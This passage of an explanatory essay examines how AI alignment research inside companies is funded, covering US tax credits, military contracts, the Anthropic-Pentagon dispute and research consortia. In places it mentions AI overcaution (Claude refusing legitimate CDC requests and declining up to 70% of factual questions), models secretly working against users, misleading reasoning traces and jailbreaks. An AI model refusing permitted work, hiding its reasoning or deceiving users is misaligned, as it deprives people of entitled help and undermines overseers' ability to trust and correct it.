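The rules are in Section 41 of the American Internal Revenue Code, *Credit for increasing research activities*. Wages qualify if the employee does research, directly supervises it or directly supports it. Payments to use another company's computers, including through cloud computing, can also qualify. Chips that the company owns do not qualify, because they are equipment that wears out over several years. A company that rents out similar computers, as Google does, can lose some or all of the credit for computers it rents from others. If a company pays an outside organisation for research, 65% of the payment usually counts.

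The company must also intend the results to be useful in a new or improved product, process or technique that it will sell or use. Better reliability is an acceptable aim, so most product alignment work should pass this test. Long-horizon alignment research would have more difficulty passing. The company could argue that it will need the results for later models, and Section 41 sets no deadline for using them, but the tax authorities might not accept that argument for the most theoretical work.

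Section 41 also excludes social science, routine quality testing, work on a product already in commercial production, and research that someone else funds. A study of why people trust chatbots might count as social science, and a standard set of safety tests might count as routine testing. Research outside the United States does not qualify either, so Google cannot claim the credit for alignment researchers in London, although Britain has its own tax relief.

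### What the example team would receive

A company that claims the credit must either subtract it from its deductions for the same costs or accept a credit that is 21% smaller. More than 90% of corporations chose the smaller credit in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Suppose a company that already claims the credit for other research sets up the example team, rents all of the team's computing, and can count the full $200 million a year:

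| Year | Team's spending above its base | Credit | Credit after the 21% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 million | $28.0 million | $22.1 million |
| 2 | $167 million | $23.3 million | $18.4 million |
| 3 | $133 million | $18.7 million | $14.7 million |
| 4 onwards | $100 million | $14.0 million | $11.1 million |

At steady spending, the company saves $11.1 million a year in tax. It pays no tax on that saving, so the credit is worth the same as $14 million of profit before tax. The other figures in the decision rule are before tax, so *S* is $14 million, or 7% of the team's cost. If the company owned its chips, only the $100 million of pay would qualify, and *S* would halve to $7 million, or 3.5% of the cost.

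The credit also slightly discourages sudden cuts. If the company closes an established team, its spending falls at once but its base takes three years to catch up. In the first year, the company saves $200 million in costs but receives $22.1 million less credit than if it had kept the team.

### Immediate and delayed deductions

Companies can deduct research costs whether or not they claim the credit, but Congress has changed how soon they can do so. From 1954 to 2021, they could deduct the full cost in the year they spent the money, which accountants call expensing. A 2017 law made them spread the deduction over five years, starting with tax year 2022. According to Rebecca Lester, an accounting professor quoted by the Stanford economic policy institute SIEPR, Congress added this rule to make a package of tax cuts look less expensive and expected to remove it later.

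In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for research in the United States, for tax years beginning after 2024. Companies must still spread the cost of foreign research over 15 years, according to Tax Foundation, an American research group. Morgan Lewis' *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025) says companies could deduct domestic research costs from earlier years that they had not yet deducted over one or two years.

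If the company can deduct the example team's whole $200 million cost immediately, it saves $42 million in tax in the first year. Under the 2022 rule, it could deduct only 10% that year, so it would save $4.2 million and initially have $37.8 million less cash.

Most of this is a delay, because the company deducts the rest later. By the sixth year of steady spending, deductions left over from earlier years would bring the total deduction back to $200 million a year. By then the company would have paid $105 million more tax than under immediate deduction, and would recover it only if it cut its research spending. At a normal return of 10%, tying up that money would cost $10.5 million a year, nearly as much as the credit saves. The 2022 rule partly offset this cost by effectively removing the 21% reduction in the credit, which was worth about $3 million a year to the example team.

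Immediate deduction does not change whether a research project is profitable, because the government bears 21% of the cost and takes 21% of any profit that follows. Of these rules, only the credit pays for research the company would otherwise reject.

### If the company makes a loss

A company with no taxable profit has no tax bill for the credit to reduce, and the government does not pay the credit in cash. The company can apply it to the previous year's tax or carry it forward for up to 20 years. At a normal return of 10%, the example team's $11.1 million credit is worth $6.9 million today if the company has to wait five years for a profit, and $4.3 million if it has to wait ten.

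Even a profitable company can generally use credits to cancel only about three quarters of its tax. To use the example team's credit at once, it would need about $70 million of taxable profit, and more if its other research also earned credits. Start-ups with yearly sales of no more than $5 million can use the credit against payroll taxes instead, but only up to $500,000 a year, which is half of one researcher's pay on the example team.

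Immediate deduction also helps a loss-making company little at first, because it only increases the loss on the tax return. The company can use that loss to reduce taxable profits in later years, but under current law by no more than 80% in any year. Some companies may therefore prefer to spread their deductions over several years.

A company without excess profits usually still owes some tax for the credit to reduce, because the normal return it earns for its shareholders counts as taxable profit. A young company that is making losses and living on its investors' capital may owe none for years, even though it may have the most trouble paying for research.

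### Do tax incentives raise research spending?

Economists measure how research spending responds to its cost with an elasticity, the percentage by which spending rises when the cost falls by 1%. An influential early study by Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen estimated it from changes in tax rules across nine rich countries from 1979 to 1997. A 10% fall in the cost of research raised spending by just over 1% in the short run and just under 10% in the long run, a long-run elasticity of about 1. But governments may introduce tax relief alongside other policies that help research, which makes comparisons between countries hard to interpret.

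Nirupama Rao studied American companies' tax returns from the first decade of the research credit. A company's research spending affects the credit it receives, so Rao used companies' earlier characteristics to predict how each change in the law would affect them. Rao estimated an elasticity of about 2, meaning that a 1% fall in the after-tax cost of research raises research spending by about 2%.

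A change in British law allowed a cleaner comparison. In August 2008 the government raised the size limits for its more generous relief for small and medium-sized firms, doubling the asset limit from €43 million to €86 million. *Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2020) compared firms whose 2007 assets were just below €86 million with firms just above. The two groups should have been alike in other ways, since few firms could have adjusted their 2007 assets to suit the new limit.

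The relief cut the cost of research by about a fifth for firms that gained access to it. Firms just below the limit more than doubled their R&D, and their patenting rose by about 60%. The implied elasticity is about 4, but it probably doesn't apply to large companies. In the version published in 2023, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues attribute the large effects to firms that were short of money. Unlike the American credit, the British scheme also paid cash to small firms that made no profit.

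The American change of 2022 was a test in the opposite direction. It took effect at the start of each company's tax year, so companies whose year began in January were affected months before those whose year began in July. *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) used this difference to compare affected companies with those not yet affected. The share of profit that affected companies paid in tax rose by about 10 percentage points.

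An earlier version of the study, Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2024), reports that R&D fell among companies that were research-intensive, short of funds or active only in the United States. The most research-intensive companies together spent $12.2 billion less on R&D in the first year. Affected companies also bought less equipment and bought back fewer shares.

These cuts are surprising because the rule mainly changed when companies could deduct their research costs. A company with plenty of cash could have paid the extra tax and waited for the later deductions. A company without spare profits might have to cut research after a similar change, even if the research was still worth its full cost.

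An AI company that can raise billions of dollars probably responds less to a fall in research costs than a small British manufacturer does. If its elasticity were 2, as in Rao's study, a 7% fall in cost would increase alignment spending by about 14%. The example team of 100 researchers would then have about 88 without the credit, or about 93 if the elasticity were 1. But these studies cover all R&D, and nobody has estimated the response for alignment research.

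### Relabelled costs and higher pay

Companies can also respond to tax relief by relabelling ordinary costs as research. Chen and others found that relabelling accounted for about 30% of the increase in R&D that followed tax incentives in China, according to Dechezleprêtre and colleagues. There were also signs of it in the United States when the tax credit began in 1981. Grant Thornton, an accounting firm, says a 1984 paper estimated that companies increased qualifying R&D by 21.3% and reduced other R&D by 4%. The British results are more convincing because patents also rose, and relabelling alone would not produce new inventions.

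Some of the money may also go to higher salaries. Wages made up 70% of the spending that qualified for the American credit in 2014. If skilled researchers are scarce, companies that receive the credit may use it to outbid one another for the same people. Their recorded research spending would then rise without them doing any more research, which could easily happen in AI.

### Why a uniform subsidy does not favour basic research

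The research credit pays the same rate for a chemist exploring a new class of molecules as for an engineer improving next year's product. In Akcigit and colleagues' model of the French economy, firms do too little basic research, because they ignore most of its spillovers, and too much applied research, partly because each firm is trying to take business from its rivals. A uniform subsidy increases both, so it makes the excess of applied research worse.

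The best policy in the model subsidises basic research by 49% and applied research by 11%. If the government treated long-horizon alignment research as basic, it would pay $98 million of the example team's $200 million budget, leaving $102 million for the other gains in the decision rule to cover. If it treated the work as applied, it would pay $22 million.

That difference of $76 million a year would give companies a strong reason to call applied work basic. Akcigit and colleagues found that a targeted subsidy was still beneficial as long as misclassification stayed below about 50%. The exact rates are less certain because they depend on the model. The benefits of alignment research also may not spread between industries as the benefits of chemistry do.

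A subsidy for alignment research alone would be even harder to police. Training a model on people's judgements began as alignment research, but it also made chatbots much more useful. A company could truthfully describe the same experiment as a safety study or as product development, whichever earned more tax relief.

### The same discount for capability research

Under the current rules, companies have no reason to choose one description over the other. The credit makes alignment research cheaper, but it does the same for capability research, which aims to make models more powerful. If both qualify, a company deciding where to put its next ten researchers gets the same credit either way. Immediate deduction also treats both kinds of research the same.

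A tax credit that raises capability and alignment budgets by the same percentage also adds more money to the larger one. Suppose a company would spend $5 billion a year on capability research and $200 million on alignment without the credit. If the credit raises both by 14%, capability research gains $700 million and alignment gains $28 million. Alignment's share of the total stays just under 4%, but the models that alignment researchers have to study may advance faster.

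If the tax authorities decide that long-horizon research isn't connected closely enough to a product, $1 million of it still costs the company $1 million, while $1 million of capability research costs the equivalent of $930,000. On cost alone, the company would then have a small extra reason to move its researchers to capability work.

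## When do governments pay for research inside companies?

A government that pays a company directly can choose the research, whereas a tax credit covers the same share of almost any research. Direct payments also count towards *S* in the decision rule. In the United States, most of this money has come from the armed forces, which cared more about better weapons and communications than about science.

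### Contracts, competitions and overheads

The simplest arrangement is a research contract. The government sets a problem and deadlines, and pays as the company delivers results. If it pays the full cost, the company needs no other reason to do the research, but the researchers lose much of their freedom to choose problems. If the work is classified, they also lose the right to publish.

A government can instead let companies pay for the research and reward the best result with a large order. An air force that holds a design competition for a new fighter may pay for only part of the design work. The companies pay for the rest because the winner could sell hundreds of aircraft.

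American defence contractors can also recover some of the cost of research they choose themselves. They add the cost to their overheads, along with costs like rent and accounting, and the Pentagon pays its share through the price of its contracts. If a company does half of its business under such contracts and spends $200 million on eligible research, the Pentagon pays about $100 million of it. Large contractors can claim only for projects of potential interest to the military. The economist Frank Lichtenberg calculated that, in the long run, this subsidy was much larger than the research tax credit Congress introduced in 1981.

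According to National Science Foundation statistics, the federal government paid for about 59% of the R&D that American businesses carried out in 1959. By the early 2020s its share had fallen to about 4%, mainly because companies' own spending had grown much faster.

### Military money at Bell Labs

AT&T paid for the research that produced the transistor, and the armed forces then helped pay to develop it. The historian Thomas Misa found that by 1953 military money covered half of Bell Labs' spending on transistor development. Early transistors cost far more than vacuum tubes, but the Army would pay extra for lighter field equipment.

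The economist Kenneth Flamm estimated that the government also paid for nearly 60% of computer research at AT&T, IBM and five other companies between 1949 and 1959.

In both cases the military paid mostly for development. This helped basic research indirectly, because the company gained equipment, trained engineers and a market for new devices. But Bell Labs physicists whose questions didn't interest the military still depended on money from telephone customers.

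### Do government contracts add to private research?

A government contract may pay for research that the company would have done anyway. The company can then cut its own spending, leaving the total unchanged. But an early study by Levy and Terleckyj, cited in *Has Corporate Science Really Declined* (Knott, 2025), found that each federal dollar for research contracts with industry was associated with 27 cents more private research. The study used national totals, though, and many things can make public and private spending rise together.

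*Private Investment in R&D to Signal Ability to Perform Government Contracts* (Lichtenberg, 1986) followed individual companies over time. It estimated that about 30% of private industrial research in 1984 was related to government procurement, mostly for defence. Rising federal demand accounted for almost half of the growth in private research between 1979 and 1984.

In the 1988 journal version, Lichtenberg distinguished between contracts won in competition and contracts awarded without it. An extra dollar of competitive contracts went with about 54 cents more private research, while non-competitive contracts did not increase it. Companies were spending their own money to show that they could do the work, so by choosing what to reward, the government influenced a good deal of research it never directly paid for.

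Even company-level comparisons can mislead if governments give contracts to industries that are already growing. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) dealt with this by using changes in military budgets, which depend largely on wars and politics. They predicted how much each industry would gain from a change in its country's total defence research spending. If aerospace usually received 40% of that money and the total rose by $1 billion, for example, the predicted gain for aerospace would be $400 million, whether or not aerospace companies had promising ideas that year.

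*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) found that 10% more government-funded research led to 5% to 6% more privately funded research. It used data on industries across rich countries and on individual French firms. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries. The American think tank ITIF (2019) reports a smaller figure, 4.3%, from a draft of the study that used the same approach.

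These percentages cannot apply to AI today. Suppose a government pays for $100 million of research in an industry that spends $10 billion of its own. Raising that funding by 10% would cost the government $10 million and, by this estimate, bring in at least $500 million of private money, which is hard to believe. The estimate is more useful for industries such as aerospace, where the government is a major customer.

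### When the contracts end

If government contracts lead companies to spend more of their own money on research, losing those contracts should reduce that spending. Lichtenberg estimated that if a company lost $100 million of competitive contracts and saw no prospect of winning more, it would also cut its own research spending by about $54 million.

The government can protect a laboratory from this by owning it. AT&T managed Sandia, a government-owned nuclear weapons laboratory, until 1993, when another company took over and the laboratory carried on. A company's own laboratory doesn't have this protection. If a government paid $120 million of the example team's $200 million cost, the other terms in the decision rule would have to cover only $80 million. When the contract ended, a company without excess profits would have to find another $120 million or cut the team.

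### What the Pentagon bought from AI companies

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. OpenAI's agreement covered prototype AI systems for combat and administration. Anthropic's two-year agreement was meant to "integrate and optimize AI capabilities" across the department, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon was paying mainly to adapt and use the companies' models, not to research how to align later ones.

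The sums were also small for companies this large. Anthropic could receive at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of its annual revenue at the late-2026 rate. If the Pentagon paid that share of the example team's cost through overheads, it would contribute $300,000 a year. It might not pay even that, because prototype agreements of this type are exempt from many of the usual procurement rules.

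### Public money for alignment

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, a programme specifically for alignment that offers researchers grants and computing time. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, reports that the first round supported projects in eight countries. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports more than 800 applications and names the non-profit LawZero among the winners.

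The leading AI companies are donors to this programme. Cummings reports that OpenAI committed $7.5 million and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also contributed. For-profit organisations can also apply for funding if they pass background checks, according to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants. But the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gives a typical range of £50,000 to £1 million per project. At the example team's rates, a £1 million grant (about $1.3 million) would not cover one researcher and their computing for a year. The entire first round, about $36 million, would cover 18 researchers and their computing for a year.

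Apart from tax relief, no government appears to pay for a long-horizon alignment team inside a frontier AI company. Officials may see little reason to subsidise a company worth more than a trillion dollars, especially if it might do the research anyway. They may also prefer to fund universities and non-profits, which are more likely to publish everything they find. But governments have subsidised companies' research when they feared losing an industry, as when the US government helped pay for SEMATECH, the chipmakers' research consortium.

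### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over how the military could use Claude. The company had relaxed its usual terms for defence customers to allow offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address.

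On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or obtain Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

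Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, using two laws intended to keep compromised equipment out of government systems. Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

### The government's case

The Pentagon argued that elected governments and the law should decide how the armed forces fight. On this view, a supplier that can rule out lawful uses has a say in military decisions that nobody elected it to make. Emil Michael, the official in charge of defence research, said Anthropic had suggested that the military could call the company in real time to ask for an exception, but having to do that during an operation could get people killed.

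Michael also argued that the military could not rely on a model whose maker might change its behaviour. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, and Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use.

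An earlier incident gave the worry some basis. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Nobody suggested sabotage, but the case shows that safeguards can get in the way of legitimate government work.

The argument about remote interference was weaker. Anthropic showed that it could not alter or shut down a model running on military systems, or see what the military asked it. The limits existed only in the contract. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, though the military tests each version before using it.

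### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled for the government by two votes to one.

| | San Francisco court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law (Section 3252) | A 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
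| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's rights | Harmless, since Anthropic could respond later |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The two courts could disagree about the designation because the laws define the risk differently. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. It held that good intentions were no defence under the broader law, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the military cannot keep using an old version forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also took seriously the danger of "overly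 constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in an operation.

The rulings are harder to reconcile on the government's motives. Lin pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before calling it a danger. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. In April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. These facts make it hard to believe that the government really feared sabotage, and fit better with the view that it wanted the technology without the conditions.

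Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the 2018 law covered deliberate and deceptive subversion, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between obeying and being designated. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, also says the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain.

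### After the rulings

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November.

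Even a complete victory would not bring back the contract. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, and it has chosen others. In September Michael said that the military had moved about 90% of its classified work on Claude to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that depending on a single model had been a mistake. AT&T could argue in the 1950s that the armed forces had no substitute for the Bell System, but Anthropic's military customers replaced it within months.

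### What a military customer would pay for

Alignment research is meant to serve both developers and users, but in this dispute they disagreed. The Pentagon wanted a model that would carry out any lawful order, while Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses regardless of the order.

The armed forces still have reasons to value some alignment research, because product alignment work can make a model less likely to misread instructions or stop halfway through a task. If the Pentagon chose suppliers partly by how well they could demonstrate control of their models, companies might spend more of their own money on the problem, as the contractors Lichtenberg studied did to win design competitions. But when Michael praised the replacements for Claude, he mentioned that users liked ChatGPT better and that xAI's Grok was faster.

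Long-horizon research is harder to sell to such a customer because it may show that a model is unsafe for the customer's intended use. Amodei based his proposed limits partly on what Anthropic knew about its models' "edge cases, and failure modes". A customer that wants those limits removed has little reason to pay for more evidence supporting them.

Anthropic risked far more than its $100 million a year from the Pentagon. It told the San Francisco court that the full set of government measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. If revenue fell by $2 billion, and the company would have kept 40 cents of each dollar, it would be $800 million worse off, four times the example team's yearly budget. However, the government objected to contract terms, not to research. OpenAI and Google, which also employ alignment researchers, still supply the Pentagon.

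Accepting the Pentagon's terms may make it more expensive for a company to hire researchers. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic. If enough researchers agree with them, refusing a military contract could make hiring cheaper, though the saving would have to be very large to make up for the lost sales.

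## Can rival companies pay for basic research together?

Companies can also fund research together through a research consortium, an organisation that several companies, often competitors, pay to do work they can all use. In the decision rule, the other members' contributions count towards *S*, just as government money does.

### Why companies join and why they leave

In a consortium, each member pays only part of the cost, and some of the rivals that would have benefited for free help pay. In the earlier example, a safety method costs $50 million a year and is worth $25 million a year to each of four companies. If they split the cost equally, each pays $12.5 million a year and comes out $12.5 million ahead.

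However, if the consortium publishes its results, each company would gain even more by leaving and letting the others pay. If one leaves, the other three pay $16.7 million each and still gain. If two leave, the remaining two pay $25 million each and gain nothing, so they have no reason to continue.

Members can also free ride without leaving, by sending the consortium their weaker researchers and keeping their best people and ideas in-house. They may disagree about what to study, since a company with a large laboratory can wait ten years for a result, while a small company may need something it can use next year.

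### When cooperation leads to more research

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, modelled two firms that choose their research budgets and then compete for customers. Each firm's research lowers its own production cost, and part of the saving spills over to its rival. They found that firms do more research if they set their budgets together, provided that more than half of the saving spills over. If less than half does, they do less.

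One firm's research lowers its rival's costs, but it also makes the firm a tougher competitor. When more than half of the cost saving spills over, the rival gains overall. A firm deciding alone ignores that gain, while cooperating firms count it and spend more. With smaller spillovers, the research harms the rival overall, so cooperating firms spend less than they would alone.

For example, suppose each firm can make a product for $100, nobody would pay more than $200 for it, and the price falls by $1 for every thousand units sold. Cutting a firm's own cost by $10 a unit takes $100,000 of research, and cutting it by $20 takes $400,000. The model then gives these budgets:

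| Share of the saving that reaches the rival | Each firm's research budget, set alone | Each firm's research budget, set together |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $693,000 | $252,000 |
| 50% | $494,000 | $494,000 |
| 80% | $308,000 | $977,000 |

In a correction to the article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) add that general research tends to spill over more than applied development. Basic research should therefore suit cooperation best. But the model assumes both firms stick to the joint plan, so it leaves out free riding.

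It also shows why governments worry that firms cooperating on research will cooperate on sales too. If the firms in the last row also agreed on how much to sell, each would spend more on research, about $1.4 million, but together they would sell 84,000 units at $116 instead of 104,000 at $96.

### The 1984 law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these, such as price fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by weighing benefits against harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason.

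The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced the legal risk of joint research, and Congress extended it to joint production in 1993. Under the law, courts must apply the rule of reason to contracts for joint research (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Companies that notify the government can also limit damages to the harm they caused, instead of the usual three times that amount. The law does not protect agreements to fix prices, restrict output or divide up customers.

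### Four consortia

| Consortium | Members | Yearly budget | Main work | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), founded 1972 | Hundreds of electricity companies | Around $400 million in recent years | Power plants, grids, nuclear safety | Still operating |
| Bellcore, 1984 | Seven regional telephone companies | About $1 billion | Software and standards, with some basic research | Members sold it in 1997 |
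| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), 1982 | About 20 computer and electronics companies at its height | Roughly $50–75 million | AI, software, chip design | Members voted to close it in 2000 |
| SEMATECH, 1987 | 14 American chipmakers | About $200 million, nearly half from the government | Chip manufacturing | Government funding ended in the 1990s; a New York university absorbed it in 2015 |

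Unlike AI companies, the members of EPRI and Bellcore were at first mostly local monopolies that did not compete with one another, and regulators let them recover much of the cost from customers. Bellcore, which the local telephone companies set up after the AT&T break-up, lost this advantage when its owners began preparing to enter one another's markets. EPRI's members originally paid for a common programme, but when competition reached the electricity industry in the 1990s, EPRI let them choose which projects to fund, and this favoured work with quick results.

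MCC had the most ambitious plans for basic research. Its founders worried about a Japanese government project to build intelligent computers, and they planned programmes lasting up to ten years. In one of these, Cyc, researchers tried to give a computer common sense by writing down millions of everyday facts. MCC's first head, Bobby Inman, turned down many of the employees that member companies offered and recruited most of his researchers elsewhere. Members later pressed for results they could use sooner, and Cyc became a separate company in the 1990s.

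SEMATECH was meant to help American chipmakers catch up with Japanese rivals in manufacturing, not to do basic research. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, report that members paid 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for 6 to 30 months each.

Even with this practical aim, members argued about SEMATECH's direction. It spent less than $30 million on projects with chip equipment makers in 1989, and about $130 million of its $233 million budget in 1991. LSI Logic, Micron and Harris left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had stopped developing manufacturing methods and was giving cash to equipment makers.

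Only MCC and Bellcore did much basic research, and neither kept it going for long. EPRI has lasted, but mostly by doing applied work.

### Did SEMATECH replace its members' own research?

Irwin and Klenow considered two explanations for SEMATECH. Its members might have been committing themselves to research that none would have done alone, which should have raised their total research spending. Or they might have been sharing work that each would otherwise have repeated, which should have lowered it.

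To find out, Irwin and Klenow collected accounts covering 1970 to 1993 from 71 American chip companies. The sample included only six of SEMATECH's 14 founders, because members such as IBM and AT&T were not mainly chipmakers. They compared how R&D changed as a share of sales at members and non-members, allowing for each company's usual spending, its age and industry conditions each year.

They estimated that membership lowered companies' R&D spending by about 1.4% of sales. In 1991 members in the sample spent $2.2 billion on R&D, about $300 million less than they would have spent without SEMATECH. These figures include payments to SEMATECH, so spending in members' own laboratories fell by more.

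Members' R&D still rose, from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, but non-members' rose more, from 7.4% to 11.3%. The estimated fall therefore depends on the assumption that members would have followed a similar trend without SEMATECH, and some non-members may have been catching up. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later assessment, calls the effect small and only marginally significant. That seems too harsh, since the fall is more than twice its standard error in seven of Irwin and Klenow's eight estimates. But companies chose whether to join, so SEMATECH may not have caused all of the difference.

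The saving depended on having many members. In a simplified version of the model, 14 equal members each pay 1% of sales and the government matches their payments. To produce the estimated saving, each dollar SEMATECH spends on research has to replace about 9 cents of each member's own research spending. That adds up to about $1.20 across 14 members, so the research would have been worth its cost even without government money. With seven members, each dollar would have replaced only about 60 cents.

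### The Frontier Model Forum

The nearest thing to a consortium for AI safety is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists revenue of $2 million for FY 2024 and $3 million for FY 2025.

At the example team's rates, $3 million would pay for one and a half researchers and their computing for a year. The technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI alone spent $6.7 billion on R&D in the first half of 2025, or about $3 million every two hours. Under SEMATECH's rules, six members each paying the $15 million maximum would provide $90 million a year. Without the maximum, Anthropic's share at its late-2026 revenue would be $670 million, more than three times the example team's budget.

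The Frontier Model Forum also manages a $12 million AI Safety Fund, to which its founders and several philanthropists contributed. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. The second round drew more than 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Most winners were studying nearer-term dangers, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Apollo Research's project came closest to long-horizon alignment research. It aimed to detect, without looking inside the model, AI agents that secretly work against their users. The remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects", according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page.

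Most of the Forum's other work is also practical. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about security threats, dangerous capabilities and jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The Forum's *Progress Update* says this has helped them improve their own models. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a system for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks, based on what each one unlocks and how easy it is to find and use. The Forum published the system in late 2026 and invited comments until 21 December. Rivals can easily produce a shared scale together because it is useful to every member and reveals little about anyone's models.

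### Testing one another's models

Companies can also cooperate without a consortium. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. Declining avoided errors but made Claude less useful.

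Such an exercise costs little because each company already has the tests and the people to run them. It also gives each company a check by people with different blind spots and no reason to be lenient. One limitation, Felstead points out, is that the companies tested models that were already public. Testing unreleased models would catch problems earlier, but it would also show a rival what the company planned to release.

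In July 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published a joint paper about keeping models' reasoning readable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can check this text for signs of bad intentions. The researchers warned that new training methods could make the text misleading or eliminate it, and asked developers to measure how readable it remains. The paper did not bind any company, and if unreadable reasoning made a model noticeably better or cheaper to run, each company would be tempted to adopt it before its rivals did.

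### Antitrust risk for AI companies

A binding promise to keep reasoning readable might also cause legal trouble, since companies would be agreeing not to build a better product. Felstead thinks courts would probably accept most safety cooperation, including joint testing and accident reporting. An agreement to pause development is riskier because it restricts output, and the 1984 law does not protect such restrictions.

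This became a practical problem in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The complaint cites Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

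The current administration is unlikely to give the companies an exemption. It dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that most opposed an exemption but many wanted official guidance. One expert recalled that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that keep out competitors.

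Companies can still pay for research together. The lawsuit is about the pace of development, and a court would view a joint laboratory that published its results very differently. But a cautious lawyer may advise a company to avoid meetings with its rivals.

### Does alignment research suit a consortium?

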